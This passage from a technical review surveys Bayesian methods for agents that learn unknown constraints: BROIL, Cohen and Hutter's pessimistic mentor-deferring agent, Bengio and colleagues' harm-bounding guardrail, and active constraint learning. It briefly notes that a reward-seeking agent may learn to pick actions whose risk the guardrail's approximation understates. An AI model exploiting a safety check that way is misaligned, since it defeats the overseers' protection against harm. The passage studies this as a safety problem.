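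In the other test, a demonstrator in a grid had kept to white cells, and the agent had to decide whether to take a short cut across red ones. When the agent measured its own return, it crossed a red cell even with $\lambda=0$, because some rewards in the posterior penalised white cells almost as heavily as red, which made a longer white path risky too. When it measured its return relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely with $\lambda=0$. The cautious choice therefore depended on the measure of performance as well as on the degree of risk aversion. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with earlier methods across the same posterior that BROIL had optimised over, so this test favours BROIL, just as the drone tests favour their planner.

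BROIL may also hedge by choosing at random, which suits penalties better than prohibitions. Suppose exactly one of two otherwise equal routes is closed, and the agent doesn't know which. If it tosses a coin on every trip, its expected loss is $V/2$ per trip whichever route is closed, so its tail risk is lower than if it picked one route and kept to it. Over ten trips, however, tossing a coin makes it 99.9% likely to break the constraint at least once, against 50% if it keeps to one route. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety", and it needs a posterior, which is slow to compute in complex tasks. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to reinforcement learning, with a posterior inferred from preferences between demonstrations.

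### The worst case over probable hypotheses

Another compromise keeps the worst case but drops hypotheses that the data have made improbable. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the total. (This $\beta$ is a level of pessimism, unrelated to the Boltzmann parameter.) The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over the models it has kept:

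$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi.$$

With an optimal driver and a 10% prior, {a, b} has a posterior probability of 90%. An agent with $\beta=0.85$ keeps only {a, b} and uses d at any $V$. An agent with $\beta=0.95$ also keeps {a, b, d} and avoids d once $V$ exceeds 3.

A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand control to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's value under those models exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

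Their main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. The agent will never be the first to cause it, with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ compares it with an alternative model $\mu_E$, which agrees with the truth until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The proof runs as follows:

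1. While $E$ has not happened, the two models make the same predictions, so the probability of $\mu_E$ stays at $c_E$ times that of the truth.
2. Unlucky data can lower the probability of the truth, but the chance that it ever falls to $1/m$ of its prior value is at most $1/m$.
3. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent therefore probably keeps $\mu_E$ in its set at all times.
4. Any policy that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

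Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, which makes the theorem attractive for prohibitions that designers cannot write down. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring falls to zero. The agent can even do better than the mentor. If a mentor chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

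The theorem requires the agent's model class to contain the true model and be rich enough to include $\mu_E$. The real rewards must stay above some positive minimum, and the mentor must be trustworthy, since the theorem does not rule out the mentor causing $E$. Even when these conditions hold, the required pessimism can be extreme. If $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-8}$. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long run of actions by the mentor could raise the true model's probability before the agent takes over. This would increase $w(\mu)$ but leave $c_E$ unchanged, and designers cannot calculate $c_E$ if they cannot describe $E$.

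The argument also applies to harmless events. Driving through d for the first time is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent waits for the mentor to do it, even if d is open. Once the mentor drives through d and rewards continue, this refutes the model that predicted disaster.

Computing the agent's policy is intractable in general, and its performance guarantees hold only in the limit. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a stronger performance guarantee. Its agent also hands control to a mentor when acting on its own looks risky, and its total shortfall relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. The paper proves a similar safety result for events that are simple to describe, and leaves computable approximations to future work.

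### Bounding the probability of harm

A designer may prefer to check each proposed action instead of replacing the agent's whole policy. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive bounds for such a check. The system ranks hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Call the resulting set $I^\alpha$, and let $P(i^*)$ be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

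$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*)\le\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid i)$$

for every action at every time. The reason is again that the posterior probability of the truth is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, so the truth stays in the set. The guardrail rejects an action if the right-hand side exceeds a chosen limit.

This rule solves a problem that the pure worst case cannot. The careless driver described earlier takes the best open route on 95% of trips and a random route, open or not, on the rest. These trips do not prove that c is open, so a strict worst-case agent must avoid all four routes. Suppose instead that the 15 constraints that leave at least one route open have equal prior probability, and let $\alpha=10^{-5}$. Each trip through c is 77 times as probable under {a, b} or {a, b, d} as under any other constraint, so three trips remove the other 13 from the set. The bound on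 harm is then 0 for c and 1 for a, b and d, and the theorem holds with 99.98% probability. The agent can now use c, but it must still avoid d because the trips do not show whether it is open.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data from a fixed distribution. With enough data, the hypothesis that maximises posterior probability times predicted harm will not understate the true risk. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. It also assumes that different hypotheses predict different data, but {a, b} and {a, b, d} predict the same data when the driver is optimal.

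The guardrails were tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers that explodes if a payout is too high, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the agent started with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses about the payouts. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as using the average risk under the posterior, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

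A 95% guarantee in this experiment would require $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end. The limit on risk per action also matters. Even a guardrail given the true hypothesis allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because 25 actions in a row at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include overcaution, computing the posterior, finding the most cautious hypothesis quickly, and correcting for errors in a learned approximation. Such errors are especially troublesome for a guardrail because an agent looking for high-reward actions may learn to find those whose risk the approximation understates.

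### Asking and sensing

Often the agent can find out whether d is open before committing to a route. If it would otherwise go through c, at a cost of 8, a certain answer lowers its expected cost to $5+3p$, saving $3(1-p)$ on average. This is 2.7 units if d has a 10% chance of being closed, but only 0.5 if the chance is 83%. The agent should be willing to accept up to that much in extra cost to find out for one trip, and up to twenty times as much if the roadworks will last for twenty trips. An agent that knows only that d is undetermined can work out only that the answer is worth at most 3 units per trip.

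Looking before entering works in a similar way. Suppose the agent can drive up to d, see whether it is closed, and turn back to c at an extra cost of $t$. Trying d is then better than going straight to c if

$$t<\frac{3(1-p)}{p},$$

which is 27 units at a 10% chance of closure and 0.6 at 83%. The loss $V$ no longer matters, because the agent never enters a closed route. The drone in the maze had this advantage, since it could see obstacles in time to brake.

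Sensors differ in how much information they provide and how quickly a planner can use it. In experiments by Chou and colleagues, updating the belief with a laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because the scan showed whether each point was free. Updating it with a single bump of the robot arm took 30 minutes, because the bump showed only that at least one of 300 points had touched something.

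When nobody is available to answer, the agent may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies agents that can abstain when an input looks unfamiliar and a mistake could be irreparable. In the worst case, an algorithm that always begins by exploring can have an infinite expected loss relative to the best policy. Abstaining is more practical for a system that can postpone a decision than for a car already in traffic.

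An observer can also ask for a demonstration instead of an answer, such as a trip by an optimal driver while c is expensive. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, from December 2025, automates the choice of task for obstacles in continuous space. Its algorithm draws possible forbidden regions from a Gaussian-process posterior and, for each one, finds the point on the boundary where the posterior is most uncertain. It then places a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should touch the boundary near that point. The boundary may curve either way there, so the algorithm tries two placements, one along the boundary and one across it.

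The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random, and measured the share of sampled points that each method classified correctly.

| Simulated task | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |

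For the quadcopter, choosing the tasks rather than picking them at random cut the error rate from 5.8% to 0.8%. Most of the random method's errors were near the edges of obstacles, where short paths tend to run, so the improvement probably matters more to a planner than one would expect from the percentages. Choosing the tasks also worked better on a robot arm, both in simulation and on real hardware, though the researchers give no accuracy figures because the arm's seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

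These results depend on demonstrators following locally optimal paths, as the simulated ones did by design. The algorithm also sometimes proposes a start or goal that has only a 30% to 55% chance of being safe under its posterior. A demonstrator who knows the constraint can refuse such a request, which would show that the proposed place is forbidden, but one who doesn't know the constraint would have to violate it to discover it.
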